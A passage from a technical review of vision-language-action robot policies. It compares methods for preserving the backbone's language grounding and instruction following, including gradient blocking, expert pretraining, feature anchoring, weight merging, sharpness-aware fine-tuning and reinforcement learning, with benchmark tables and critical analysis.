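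π0 needed 7.5 times as many training steps as the new method to reach similar performance at clearing a table. But π0-FAST, which has action tokens and no separate expert, learned as quickly as the new method, so the speed probably comes from the tokens. Freezing the backbone altogether gave 0% performance, which Driess and colleagues attribute to VLMs having had no training on robot data.

*Wiring Matters* (2026) found similar interference from a different untrained component, an extra output head for affordances (ways a robot can use an object). The policy averaged about 93% success on LIBERO without the head, 85.5% when the head's gradient reached the backbone, and 96.2% when a stop-gradient blocked it. Success on the Object suite stayed at 100% even with the gradient. The policy can infer the task from that suite's layouts without the instruction, so this result fits the paper's explanation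 that the gradient damaged the backbone's use of instructions.

### Preparing the expert first

In *APT*, Xu and colleagues explain the harm differently. They argue that a randomly initialised expert drifts towards predicting actions from the image alone, because the instruction adds little information in most robot data, and that its gradients then bias the backbone in the same way. If so, blocking those gradients protects the backbone but doesn't correct the expert, and it would be better to prepare the expert before it can change the backbone.

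Their method follows from splitting the policy into two factors:

$$\pi(a\mid v,\ell)\ \propto\ p(a\mid v)\;p(\ell\mid v,a).$$

The first factor describes which movements make sense given the image $v$. The second measures how well each movement fits the instruction $\ell$. If the image shows a cup and a spoon, reaching for either is plausible, and the instruction determines which one to reach for.

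In the first stage of pretraining, the expert learns the first factor from half the data. The backbone is frozen, and a mask keeps the words from reaching the expert either directly or through the image features. In the second stage, the expert receives the instruction and doubles its number of attention layers, from 10 to 20, with a new layer after each old one. Features from the backbone enter through a learned gate,

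$$h_{\text{in}}^{(i+1)}=h_{\text{out}}^{(i)}+\sigma(\hat w_i)\,\phi_i(v,\ell),$$

where $\phi_i$ holds the features from one backbone layer and $\sigma(\hat w_i)$ is a number between 0 and 1. All the expert's layers then train on the full dataset, either with the backbone fixed or with the action loss training it too. Fine-tuning on the target task comes last.

Xu and colleagues tested the policies on two changes from LIBERO-PRO. One swaps objects while keeping the instruction, and the other changes the instruction to name a different object in the same scene. A policy that repeats a movement from training fails under both.

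| Policy | Objects swapped | Different object named | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| π0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| π0.5 | 21% | 1% | 11% |
| LangForce | 7% | 21% | 14% |
| APT, backbone fixed | 20% | 18% | 19% |
| APT, backbone trained | 27% | 28% | 27% |

Most of these policies differ in their backbones and pretraining data as well as in how they handle gradients, so only the last two rows isolate the effect of training the backbone. Training it helped, though the gains were uneven. APT with a trained backbone scored 62% on both changes in the Spatial suite but between 10% and 24% everywhere else.

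A simulated pick-and-place test evaluated the parts of the method separately. Each scene contained four objects, and the instruction named one of them and one of two containers, both chosen at random. The opening image therefore left eight possible tasks, or 3 bits of uncertainty, so a policy that ignored the instruction could not do well.

| APT variant | Seen objects | New objects | New containers | New objects and surroundings | Average |
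|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprepared expert, gradient blocked | 90% | 58% | 40% | 40% | 57% |
| Unprepared expert, gradient open | 88% | 56% | 66% | 34% | 61% |
| Prepared expert, gradient blocked | 96% | 74% | 90% | 62% | 81% |
| Prepared expert, gradient open | 98% | 84% | 92% | 58% | 83% |

Preparing the expert raised the average by more than 20 points, while the choice of gradient changed it by four points or less. This is good evidence that preparation helps, but it doesn't support Xu and colleagues' explanation well. Preparation helped just as much with the gradient blocked, when an unprepared expert can't corrupt the backbone, so most of the benefit must have come from the expert itself. The blocked variants also seem to have had a frozen backbone, since Xu and colleagues don't describe any action tokens or image-text data to train it, so these variants don't test the full method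 that Driess and colleagues proposed.

The theory behind the two stages also has a gap. Xu and colleagues argue that once the expert has learned all it can from images, the loss can fall further only if the policy uses the instruction. But that further drop is the same small amount that limits ordinary training, so the first stage doesn't strengthen the signal from language. If anything, gradient starvation should make an expert that already predicts well from images less likely to learn from words. Performance may have improved because the expert had already learned how to move, so the second stage could train it to choose where to go. A control that showed the instruction during the first stage would test whether hiding it matters.

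APT also outperformed π0.5 on a real arm. After fine-tuning on 30 demonstrations, APT succeeded in 61 of 80 trials with unseen objects, compared with 36 for π0.5. But the two policies represented actions differently, so preparation may not explain the whole gap.

### Varying the gradient and the action tokens separately

The VLM can learn about actions from the expert's gradient and from action tokens. *Should the Action Expert Train the VLM?* (Hancock, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests all four combinations of including or removing each source. Its main model is a driving VLA that combines a 2-billion-parameter VLM with a flow-matching expert. All four versions also learned from image-text data, which kept the same weight in the loss when the action tokens were dropped.

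They first compared each predicted path with the one a human driver had taken. With action tokens, blocking the gradient made little difference. Without action tokens, letting the gradient through reduced the average error by 26% on ordinary scenes and 24% on unusual ones.

In the second test, the policies drove in a simulator, where a mistake changes what the cameras show next. Hancock and colleagues measured what fraction of its route the car completed, and repeated the experiment with three training schedules.

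| Training schedule | Tokens, blocked | Tokens, open | No tokens, blocked | No tokens, open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both parts together | 0.600 | 0.703 | 0.425 | 0.601 |
| Backbone first | 0.648 | 0.646 | 0.555 | 0.587 |
| Expert first | 0.597 | 0.625 | 0.538 | 0.604 |

When the backbone and the expert trained together, letting the gradient reach the backbone raised progress by about 17% with action tokens and 40% without them. The best result came from a randomly initialised expert whose gradient reached the backbone from the first step, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that such gradients are generally harmful. The expert-first schedule resembles APT's preparation, but it didn't hide language from the expert. Letting the gradient through helped less under this schedule, although the backbone also received a third fewer updates than in the other two schedules.

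More progress didn't always mean safer driving. With action tokens and the backbone-first schedule, progress was nearly equal whether or not the action loss could train the backbone, but the share of drives with an at-fault collision rose from 7.6% to 11.7% when it could.

Blocking the gradient also did not consistently protect the model's language. Before predicting a path, the policy writes a short reason for its next manoeuvre, and a separate model judges whether the reason matches a reference. In joint training with action tokens, 64.7% of reasons passed with the gradient blocked and 64.9% with it open. Without action tokens, 56.6% passed with it blocked and 63.5% with it open.

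Hancock and colleagues then trained two manipulation policies, their own version of π0.5 and an open VLA called MolmoAct2. They measured progress on three simulated tasks: stacking blocks, putting food in a bowl, and placing a sponge on a pan.

| Policy | Tokens, blocked | Tokens, open | No tokens, blocked | No tokens, open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 version | 19.5% | 30.7% | 10.3% | 32.9% |
| MolmoAct2 | 22.0% | 24.3% | 14.5% | 36.5% |

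Letting the action loss train the backbone helped in every comparison, and the best version of each policy had no action tokens. But each task had a single fixed instruction, so a policy could score well without understanding any words. Policies also received partial credit just for bringing the gripper within 20 cm of an object. Hancock and colleagues trained each version only once, which makes the small difference for MolmoAct2 with tokens hard to interpret.

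### A similar recipe with the opposite result

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had already questioned gradient blocking in *Wall-OSS-0.5 Technical Report*. Their policy, much like Driess and colleagues' policy, combines a 3-billion-parameter VLM with an untrained expert, action tokens and image-text data. On five real-robot tasks, average progress was 57.0% when the expert's gradient reached the VLM and 31.9% when it was blocked. Blocking the gradient at first and allowing it later gave 49.6%. Allowing it throughout but without action tokens gave 36.6%, so both the tokens and the expert's gradient were important in this experiment.

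After early training, the expert's loss supplied only about 5% of the change to the backbone, but blocking its gradient nearly halved the robot's progress. Blocking it also made the flow-matching loss fall more slowly and end higher, which suggests that features trained on tokens didn't provide everything the expert needed. The four versions scored almost equally on questions about images, with the blocked one marginally ahead.

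Action tokens can damage the backbone too. In pilot runs, Yu and colleagues found that training on these tokens sharply reduced scores on questions about robot scenes unless the training data included enough image-text data from the robot's own cameras. Their final model located objects in such scenes much better than the original VLM, but scored 15 points lower on a test of general questions about photographs. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) likewise found that pretraining with one kind of action output can narrow the backbone's features to what is needed for that output. A stop-gradient on the expert can't prevent either effect.

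### Why the experiments disagree

In *FineART*, Choghari, Kooijmans and colleagues (2026) continued training the released π0.5 on 1,718 hours of two-armed manipulation. Its action expert was already trained, so if random initial weights were the only problem with letting the gradient through, blocking it should not have helped. But success across six real tasks was 26.0% with the gradient blocked and 17.3% with it open. When the policy also learned to predict its next step in words, success was 28.0% with the gradient blocked and 24.7% with it open. With 150 trials per policy, the second difference could easily be chance and the first is only suggestive.

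| Experiment | Expert at the start | What else trained the backbone | Blocked → open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driess and colleagues, drawer task | Random | Action tokens, image-text data | Instruction following got worse |
| Choghari and colleagues | Trained | Action tokens | 26.0% → 17.3% |
| Yu and colleagues | Random | Action tokens, image-text data | 31.9% → 57.0% |
| Hancock and colleagues, π0.5 version | Random | Action tokens, image-text data | 19.5% → 30.7% |
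| Hancock and colleagues, π0.5 version | Random | Image-text data | 10.3% → 32.9% |
| Xu and colleagues, pick-and-place | Random | Apparently nothing | 57% → 61% |
| Xu and colleagues, pick-and-place | Prepared on images | Apparently nothing | 81% → 83% |

The clearest pattern is that, when the backbone isn't trained on action tokens, letting the expert's gradient reach it did at least slightly better than blocking the gradient in every comparison. Blocking leaves such a backbone with no direct information about movement. How much blocking hurts depends on the expert. *Rethinking VLM Representation for VLA Initialization* (2026) found that frozen VLM features were almost useless to a small action head but began to work with a stronger diffusion expert. APT's expert has its own attention layers for images and words, which may be why APT reached 90% on seen objects with a frozen backbone, while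 Driess and colleagues' frozen policy scored 0%.

Where action tokens are present, the result seems to depend more on what the test measures. Hancock and colleagues' manipulation tasks had fixed instructions, so they measured control, and letting the expert's gradient into the backbone worked better. Driess and colleagues' drawer task required the robot to pick the named object in a new kitchen, and blocking that gradient worked better. Precise movement may need details that only the expert's loss can teach the backbone, while choosing an object depends more on what the VLM learned in pretraining.

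This division has exceptions. In the drawer task, the blocked policy was better at both the movement and following the instruction. An open gradient can also improve performance on new instructions, as it did for APT on LIBERO-PRO. *When to Switch* (2026) reports that training the backbone along with the expert raised success on tests of instructions from 21.0% to 31.0%. That experiment used a frozen backbone for comparison, so it doesn't show what gradient blocking with action tokens would have achieved.

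The strength of the expert's gradient may also matter. In Yu and colleagues' policy, this gradient was a small part of the backbone's training, and letting it reach the backbone helped. Choghari and colleagues gave the flow-matching loss ten times the weight of the action-token loss, and letting the gradient through seemed to hurt. A strong gradient could disrupt features that a weak one would only refine, but none of these experiments varied the gradient's strength.

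The expert can still learn a shortcut when the backbone is fully protected, as the SmolVLA variant with a frozen backbone and an untrained expert did in Gerigk and colleagues' background-colour test. Gradient blocking therefore addresses the kind of erosion that probes are used to detect, while preparing the expert may also change which cue it learns to use.

### The missing comparison

No experiment has yet varied the expert's preparation, the backbone's other training and the gradient together, then tested the result on new instructions. Hancock and colleagues come closest, but they never changed the instruction in their manipulation tests, and they used their expert-first schedule only for driving. Xu and colleagues changed the instruction but left out action tokens. *SCAP* (2026) compares several ways of preparing an expert, including some that hide part of the input. However, its versions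 with a frozen and a trained backbone may also differ in data or training time, and all of them freeze the backbone when learning the final tasks.

A decisive experiment would use one VLM and one set of demonstrations. It would compare a randomly initialized expert, one prepared on images alone, and one prepared on images and instructions. Each would be trained with and without action tokens, and with the action loss's gradient either blocked from the backbone or allowed through. That makes 12 versions, preferably with several training runs of each. The tests would need to change the instruction and move the objects, and a separate test would measure control using familiar instructions. The experiment should also include fine-tuning on narrow data, such as 50 demonstrations of two tasks, because most of the evidence on gradient blocking comes from large and varied datasets, and the same choice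 may not be best for small ones.

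## Which training changes make the policy use the instruction?

Adding recordings of a third object to the training data made π0 follow the instruction. Task scrubbing had the same effect on most policies with the original data, by making the cue harder to use. Other remedies change the objective, limit how far the network moves from its pretrained state, alter the optimiser, or replace the action loss with a reward for finishing the task. Each remedy targets a different step in the shortcut explanation, so whether it works also tests that step.

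### Rewarding actions that reveal the instruction

LangForce, the method that Lian and colleagues propose, adds a term for using the instruction to the action loss. The term is based on the log-likelihood ratio

$$\log\frac{p(\ell\mid v,a)}{p(\ell\mid v)},$$

which measures how much the action $a$ reveals about the instruction $\ell$ beyond what the image $v$ already shows. If the image leaves two tasks equally likely, the ratio is one bit when the action settles which task the arm is doing, and zero when the policy acts the same whatever the words.

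On average, the ratio can't exceed the entropy $H(\ell\mid v)$, which also limits how much the instruction can help in ordinary training. This entropy is zero for tasks C and D, so the objective can amplify a weak signal from the instruction but can't create one.

To estimate the ratio, Lian and colleagues add 64 learned tokens, called action queries, to the VLM's input. Only the features at these positions reach the action expert. The VLM processes its input in order, and each position has access only to what comes before it. In the vision-only branch the order is image, queries, instruction, so the queries can't draw on the instruction. In the language-conditioned branch the order is image, instruction, queries. Both branches share the same weights, and the total loss is

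$$L=0.7\,L_{\text{FM}}(H_{\text{lang}})+0.3\,L_{\text{FM}}(H_{\text{vis}})-0.1\left[\log p(\ell\mid v,H_{\text{vis}})-\mathrm{sg}\big(\log p(\ell\mid v)\big)\right],$$

where $H_{\text{lang}}$ and $H_{\text{vis}}$ are the query features from the two branches. A stop-gradient inside the second term (not shown) keeps the vision-only action loss from training the backbone, so only the expert learns to act from the image alone. The stop-gradient in the last term prevents the model from raising the ratio by getting worse at predicting the instruction from the image. At run time, the robot uses only the language-conditioned branch.

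This loss doesn't quite implement the ratio. The queries in the vision-only branch receive neither the instruction nor the recorded action, so $H_{\text{vis}}$ contains nothing about the instruction that isn't in the image. The stop-gradient also removes $\log p(\ell\mid v)$ from the weight updates. The remaining term trains the model to predict the instruction from the image, partly through the queries. This may well preserve the backbone's language ability and make the queries encode features of nameable objects, but it doesn't directly reward the language-conditioned branch for acting differently when the instruction changes.

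Average success on SimplerEnv rose from 55.2% to 66.5% with the same backbone. Adding the queries without the two-branch training gave 57.5%, so most of the gain came from the training. It isn't clear that the gain came from better use of the instruction, because SimplerEnv's four tasks involve different objects and the test never pairs the same scene with different tasks. Lian and colleagues' tests on a real arm are more relevant, because the robot had to choose among coloured blocks. For a block whose colour was missing from the demonstrations, success rose from 2 of 30 trials to 9 of 30. But the training scenes already contained several colours at once, so the policy did need the instruction to fit those recordings.

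In Xu and colleagues' LIBERO-PRO tests, LangForce scored 21% when the instruction changed and 7% when objects swapped places, while π0.5 did better with the swapped objects. The two policies differ in backbone and pretraining data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training objective. But LangForce's result is consistent with maximising the likelihood ratio. A policy can get the highest possible ratio without locating the object if it retrieves a separate memorised movement for each instruction, because its actions then reveal the instruction perfectly. Rewarding dependence on the words can therefore replace a scene shortcut with an instruction shortcut, much as strengthening the whole instruction did in the guidance experiments on π0.5.

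### Holding the features in place

If fine-tuning erodes the features that link words to objects, it should help to hold them in place. Dalal, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable VLA Finetuning via Representation Anchoring and Language-Action Alignment*, do this with a method called Anchor-Align. A frozen copy of the original VLM processes every training image and instruction alongside the policy, and the loss penalises any difference between their features:

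$$L=L_{\text{action}}+\lambda_1\,\frac{1}{U}\sum_{u=1}^{U}\frac{1}{Nd}\left\|H_u-H_u^{0}\right\|^2+\lambda_2\,L_{\text{word}}.$$

$H_u$ holds the policy's features at layer $u$ for $N$ image and text positions, with $d$ numbers each, and $H_u^0$ holds the frozen copy's features. The last term trains the backbone to predict a word for the direction of the coming movement. If a chunk moves the gripper 3 cm down and 1 cm left on average, the correct word is "down". The six direction words are generated automatically from the recorded actions, so a policy can predict them from a shortcut as easily as it can predict the actions. Only the anchoring term adds information from outside the demonstrations.

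Dalal and colleagues compared several remedies on one small policy with a 0.5-billion-parameter backbone. They reimplemented gradient blocking for it, along with MAPS, a method that limits changes to the weights.

| Training method | LIBERO-PRO, positions swapped | LIBERO-PRO average | LIBERO-Plus average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 2.3% | 61.0% | 85.1% |
| Frozen backbone | 0% | 43.1% | 59.9% |
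| Gradient blocking with image-text data | 0% | 48.5% | 72.4% |
| MAPS | 11.6% | 64.9% | 86.3% |
| Anchor-Align | 22.6% | 71.9% | 90.3% |

The first column of results is the most informative, because a policy that repeats a memorised movement fails there. The LIBERO-PRO average also includes tests that such a policy could pass, like those with reworded instructions. Even with Anchor-Align, the policy failed more than three-quarters of the trials with swapped positions.

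Ordinary fine-tuning reduced the backbone's accuracy on questions about images by 94% within 10,000 steps, while Anchor-Align kept about 65% of the original accuracy. Freezing the backbone preserved all of it, but the policy still never succeeded with swapped positions. The policy therefore has to learn to act on the backbone's features, in addition to keeping them intact.

Anchoring alone gave a LIBERO-PRO average of 68.1%, and the direction words alone gave 65.9%. When Dalal and colleagues kept the anchoring but shuffled the six words, so that "forward" might mean a movement to the right, the average fell to 61.4%. They conclude that the meaning of the words matters. The shuffled score is also lower than the 68.1% for anchoring alone, so the wrong words must have done harm, and that harm accounts for much of the gap between correct and shuffled words.

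A test on a real arm comes closest to the case where the demonstrations contain no information about the intended rule. Every demonstration had the same instruction, to put the green mug on the plate. When the instruction named the pink mug instead, a policy with ordinary fine-tuning picked up the green one in 90% of trials. With Anchor-Align, the policy picked up the pink mug in all 20 trials, but placed it correctly in only 40%. Because the colour word never changed in the demonstrations, the policy could not have learned from them that it mattered. It must have drawn on the VLM's existing link between colour words and colours. This result is easier to explain if a network uses whichever features are most available than if redundant data alone determines the rule.

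The method's extra losses evidently improve control as well as use of the instruction. On a two-armed task under familiar conditions, lifting a plate of tomatoes onto a box, success at placing the plate rose from 5% to 100%, even though the policy did not have to choose between objects.

### Different limits for different modules

In *MAPS*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) limit how far the weights move instead of how far the features move, which avoids running a second network. They first froze parts of several VLAs to find out which parts needed to change. On SimplerEnv, freezing the language layers reduced success to almost zero. Freezing DINOv2, a vision encoder that carries much of the geometric information, raised success under changed conditions from 8.9% to 33.6%.

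MAPS turns this pattern into a schedule. If the pretrained modules form an ordered list of $n$ items, from the first vision layers to the last language layers, module $k$ gets the strength

$$\lambda_k=\lambda_{\max}\left(1-\frac{k-1}{n-1}\right).$$

The method compares the gradient with the drift so far to choose the steps on which it pulls the weights back towards their pretrained values. Suppose a module's weights are 10 units from those values, and the next update would take them to 11. With $\lambda_k=1$, the method returns them to 10. With $\lambda_k=0.5$ they end at 10.5, and with $\lambda_k=0$ they stay at 11. Because $\lambda_k$ is higher for the early vision layers than for the last language layers, the early vision layers remain close to the VLM while the last language layers move freely.

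MAPS raised the success rate of a small policy, MiniVLA-OFT, from 8.9% to 35.8% under changed conditions in SimplerEnv. Using the same limit for all modules reached only 13.6%, so varying the limit by module mattered. But freezing DINOv2 alone reached 33.6%, so the full schedule added little beyond that. The gain was also smaller for two other policies, from 32.9% to 34.4% for one and from 8.7% to 17.1% for the other.

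On a real robot arm, success under changed conditions rose from 22.5% to 52.5%. Success on the training tasks rose slightly more, from 40% to 72.5%, so the method seems to have improved learning in general. The changed conditions are also a weak test of instruction following. In one of them, a Red Bull can replaced the Coke can and the instruction changed to match, so a policy might have succeeded by lifting whatever can was in front of it.

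In a harder test, policies trained on 90 LIBERO tasks were evaluated on four new suites. The best average success rate with MAPS was 7%, and MAPS improved on ordinary fine-tuning by 0.5 to 4.75 points. Protecting the pretrained weights evidently did not enable these policies to carry out new instructions.

### Writing actions as words

Another way to limit the damage is to make the robot data resemble the VLM's pretraining data. In *Actions as Language*, Hancock, Wu and colleagues (2025) rewrote the BridgeData V2 recordings as text, describing each movement in ordinary words and numbers. Their policy, VLM2VLA, writes a list of subtasks, then a rough plan such as "move down and slightly forward", and then the movement itself. It has no action expert or special action tokens. Even before fine-tuning, the VLM assigned much higher probabilities to these written actions than to actions coded as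 rarely used tokens.

Because the new data are close to the old, Hancock and colleagues argue, small changes to the weights are enough. They use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes each weight matrix $W$ and learns a correction from two thin matrices:

$$W'=W+BA.$$

For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a correction of rank 16 has about 131,000 adjustable numbers instead of 16.8 million.

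In the main test of retained knowledge, the robot had to pick up the item above a picture of Ash Ketchum, a cartoon character who doesn't appear in the robot data. VLM2VLA succeeded in 60% of 30 trials. A version that differed only in coding the digits of each action as rare tokens succeeded in 30%. The two versions did about equally well on questions about images, so the second probably hadn't lost much of its knowledge, but it was worse at turning that knowledge into movement. This is consistent with the link between knowledge and movement being unused rather than erased.

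LoRA without the change of format doesn't seem to protect a policy. Dalal and colleagues used LoRA in all their main simulation experiments, and their ordinary policy still lost nearly all its ability to answer questions about images. When another group fine-tuned π0.5 with LoRA and the model's usual flow-matching loss, the policy followed changed instructions less often than after full fine-tuning (6.75% against 26.6% on LIBERO-PRO). Both results are consistent with Hancock and colleagues' argument that low-rank updates suffice only when the data match the VLM, although the π0.5 policy may also have learned its original tasks less well.

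This approach reduces speed and precision. One cycle of writing an action took a median of 6.1 seconds, and the robot could move its gripper but not rotate it. A separate large model also had to check whether each subtask was complete.

### Merging the old weights back in

Engineers sometimes have a finished VLA and no wish to retrain it. Aissi, Sigaud and colleagues (2026), in *Bring Back Language to Actions*, combine its weights with those of the VLM it came from. For each layer they take the difference between the two sets of weights, split it into directions of decreasing strength, and choose how much of each direction to keep:

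$$W_{\text{merged}}=W_{\text{VLM}}+\sum_k\alpha_k\,\sigma_k\,u_kv_k^{\top},\qquad 0\le\alpha_k\le1.$$

The merged model is the VLM when every $\alpha_k$ is 0 and the VLA when every $\alpha_k$ is 1. With simple averaging, where every $\alpha_k$ is 0.5, a merged π0-FAST never completed a LIBERO task. Aissi and colleagues instead train about 380,000 separate coefficients and keep both source models frozen.

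For π0.5, accuracy on questions about photographs rose from 8.2% to 48.7%, close to the original VLM's 53.8%, while average success on three LIBERO suites fell only slightly, from 91.3% to 90.2%. The 16 strongest directions in each layer were enough to recover good image captions, but the policy needed about 1,000 to succeed in more than 90% of trials.

However, a model that can describe a scene again may still act without using the description. Aissi and colleagues trained the coefficients on LIBERO scenes labelled with the VLA's own actions and penalised departures from the VLA's behaviour. If the VLA reached for a remembered location, the merged model learned to do so too. The method therefore addresses erased knowledge but doesn't train the policy to use it. Aissi and colleagues say they haven't tested out-of-distribution tasks.

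### Searching for a flat minimum

The most direct test of the optimiser leaves the data, the architecture and the action loss unchanged. *Flatness Preserves Instruction Following in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) fine-tunes π0.5 with sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights whose loss stays low when they are slightly disturbed:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\|\epsilon\|\le\rho}L(\theta+\epsilon).$$

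In each training step, the optimiser first moves the weights a distance $\rho$ in the direction that raises the loss fastest. It computes the gradient there, then returns to the original weights and applies that gradient. This takes about twice as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning.

The main test keeps a familiar LIBERO scene and changes the task that the instruction requests.

| Success rate of π0.5 with a changed instruction | Ordinary fine-tuning | Sharpness-aware |
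|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-PRO, Goal | 25.0% | 43.4% |
| LIBERO-PRO, Spatial | 52.8% | 54.2% |
| LIBERO-PRO, Object | 11.6% | 42.4% |
| LIBERO-PRO, Long | 17.0% | 30.6% |
| LIBERO-PRO average | 26.6% | 42.6% |
| LangGap average | 24.5% | 41.7% |

The researchers chose $\rho$ using LIBERO-PRO itself, but all three values they tried gave between 38.8% and 43.8% in a shorter test, so this choice can't explain the improvement. The recordings and the action loss allowed a policy that followed instructions better, but ordinary training did not find it.

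The reason is less clear. In the linear model with two redundant cues, the extra step would not change how much each cue contributes. The disturbed weights have a larger error, but the gradient still points along $(B,1)$, so for $B=3$ the larger cue still supplies 90% of the output. Any benefit must therefore come from something the linear model leaves out, such as features that change during training. In plots of π0.5's internal features, objects of the same kind stayed grouped after sharpness-aware training but mixed with other kinds after ordinary fine-tuning, which suggests that sharpness-aware training erodes the features less.

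Flatness itself may not be the cause. When the researchers applied the method only to the weights that produce the actions, sharpness there fell to 0.004, about as low as with the full method, yet success was 21%, below ordinary fine-tuning. With the full method, they also measured sharpness only in those weights, because measuring it across the whole network would have needed too much memory. The sharpness figures therefore can't show which part of the network has to be flat, if any.

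Some of the gain in simulation could also come from better recall of where each named object stood in training, which is enough if the object hasn't moved. A test on a real arm partly rules this out. The researchers recorded one task for each of five table layouts, then asked for a different object, which the robot had to pick up from a new location. Average success rose from 13.8% to 36.3%.

This method can't be reliably ranked against the others by their published scores. Ordinary π0.5 scores 26.6% on changed instructions here and 1% in Xu and colleagues' tests, although both use LIBERO-PRO. That gap between copies of one model is larger than most of the gains from the remedies. Within the same set of tests, sharpness-aware training did better than a form of guidance that strengthens the instruction's effect at run time (30.2%). Adding guidance to the sharpness-aware policy raised its LIBERO-PRO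 average further but did not help on the other two benchmarks.

### Rewarding the outcome

All these methods keep an action loss. Reinforcement learning replaces it with a score for what the robot achieves. Behaviour cloning follows the gradient of $\log\pi(a_t^*\mid o_t)$, where $a_t^*$ is the recorded action. A simple form of reinforcement learning has the policy make $G$ attempts at a task and follows

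$$\sum_{i=1}^{G}A_i\sum_t\nabla\log\pi(a_{i,t}\mid o_{i,t}),\qquad A_i=R_i-\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\ne i}R_j.$$

The policy now chooses the actions itself, and $R_i$ is the total reward for attempt $i$. If two of eight attempts succeed and success earns a reward of 1, each successful attempt gets a weight of $1-\tfrac17\approx0.86$ and each failure gets $-\tfrac27\approx-0.29$. Every action in an attempt gets that attempt's weight.

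Reinforcement learning with a reward for completing the task directly addresses the problem of momentary cues. A policy that stays in its resting position can have a low action loss, but it never earns a reward. Nor does a robot that carries a box to the right room and leaves without putting it down. Reinforcement learning also trains the policy in situations that follow from its own mistakes, which demonstrations seldom contain.

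When the cues are redundant, however, so that the camera is at viewpoint A whenever the robot practises task C, the viewpoint rule succeeds every time. All eight attempts then earn the same reward, so every weight $A_i$ is zero and nothing pushes the policy towards the instruction. If the viewpoint rule succeeds more often than the policy's current behaviour, the reward will strengthen that rule.

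Practice on crossed combinations would expose the shortcut, but a policy that relies on it heavily would learn slowly. Let $p=\sigma(u)$ be the probability that the policy attempts the instructed task. The gradients of the expected reward and of the log-likelihood of a correct demonstration are

$$\frac{dp}{du}=p(1-p),\qquad \frac{d\log p}{du}=1-p.$$

At $p=0.01$, the signal is 0.0099 from reinforcement learning and 0.99 from a demonstration, which is 100 times as strong. π0 never succeeded in the crossed tests with widely separated cameras, so reinforcement learning would have no successes to reinforce there. It would probably have to start after some crossed demonstrations, or with partial rewards for approaching the right object.

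In *The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning*, Oh, Park and colleagues (2026) examined what such training changes inside VLAs. They used PPO, a common algorithm that limits how far each update can shift the policy. Much of the change was in the timestep modules, the part of the flow-matching action expert that receives the noise level $\tau$ of the current action chunk. These modules convert $\tau$ into vectors that scale and shift the features in every layer, and the vectors are the same for every image and instruction.

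To find out how much of the improvement came from these modules, Oh and colleagues reset either the modules or the rest of each trained policy to their earlier weights.

| Success rate | Before | After reinforcement learning | Only timestep modules kept | Only other weights kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, LIBERO | 87.7% | 96.5% | 95.1% | 90.5% |
| π0.5, ManiSkill | 42.2% | 89.1% | 87.5% | 49.4% |
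| π0.5, MetaWorld | 42.8% | 69.2% | 69.6% | 54.6% |
| π0.5, CALVIN | 61.8% | 87.7% | 87.0% | 62.7% |
| GR00T N1.5, LIBERO | 54.4% | 90.3% | 61.3% | 57.9% |

In π0.5, the weights of modules that receive neither the image nor the instruction were enough to preserve nearly all the improvement. These modules' output can strengthen or weaken a feature in every scene, but it can't determine where the named object is. Reinforcement learning must therefore have improved the policy's use of features it already had. Those could include π0.5's underused ability to locate objects or, equally, a remembered position that happens to be right in the training scenes. In GR00T N1.5, by contrast, neither set of weights alone preserved most of the gain.

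The updates to the timestep modules were also simpler than in behaviour cloning, with an effective rank of 6 to 30 instead of 250 to 650. But behaviour cloning produced similarly low-rank updates when Oh and colleagues restricted it to the few noise levels that the policy uses when it acts, so the lower rank isn't a sign that rewards teach a simpler rule.

These results measure success on the benchmarks' own tasks, where a shortcut can earn the full reward, so they don't show whether the policies came to depend more on the instruction. Crossed tests before and after reinforcement learning would show that, ideally comparing a policy that practised only familiar combinations with one that practised all combinations.

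Reinforcement learning can also leave the VLM's weights much closer to their original values. In *ZeroVLN*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a robot navigation system in which a VLM writes requests in words and a separate action expert carries them out. The expert first learned from planned routes while the VLM stayed frozen. Reinforcement learning then trained both, with the expert's gradient blocked from reaching the VLM's weights. The reward covered progress towards the goal and the discovery of relevant objects as well as success, so failed attempts could still earn different rewards.

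The VLM's weights changed by only 0.015%, and it largely kept its general visual abilities. The system also navigated better than two others whose VLMs were trained on the same episodes by supervised fine-tuning. But those VLMs were trained to output image positions or numerical movement commands, while this one still used ordinary language. The comparison therefore can't separate the benefit of the reward from that of ordinary language, which the VLM could already use and which had helped VLM2VLA without any reward.
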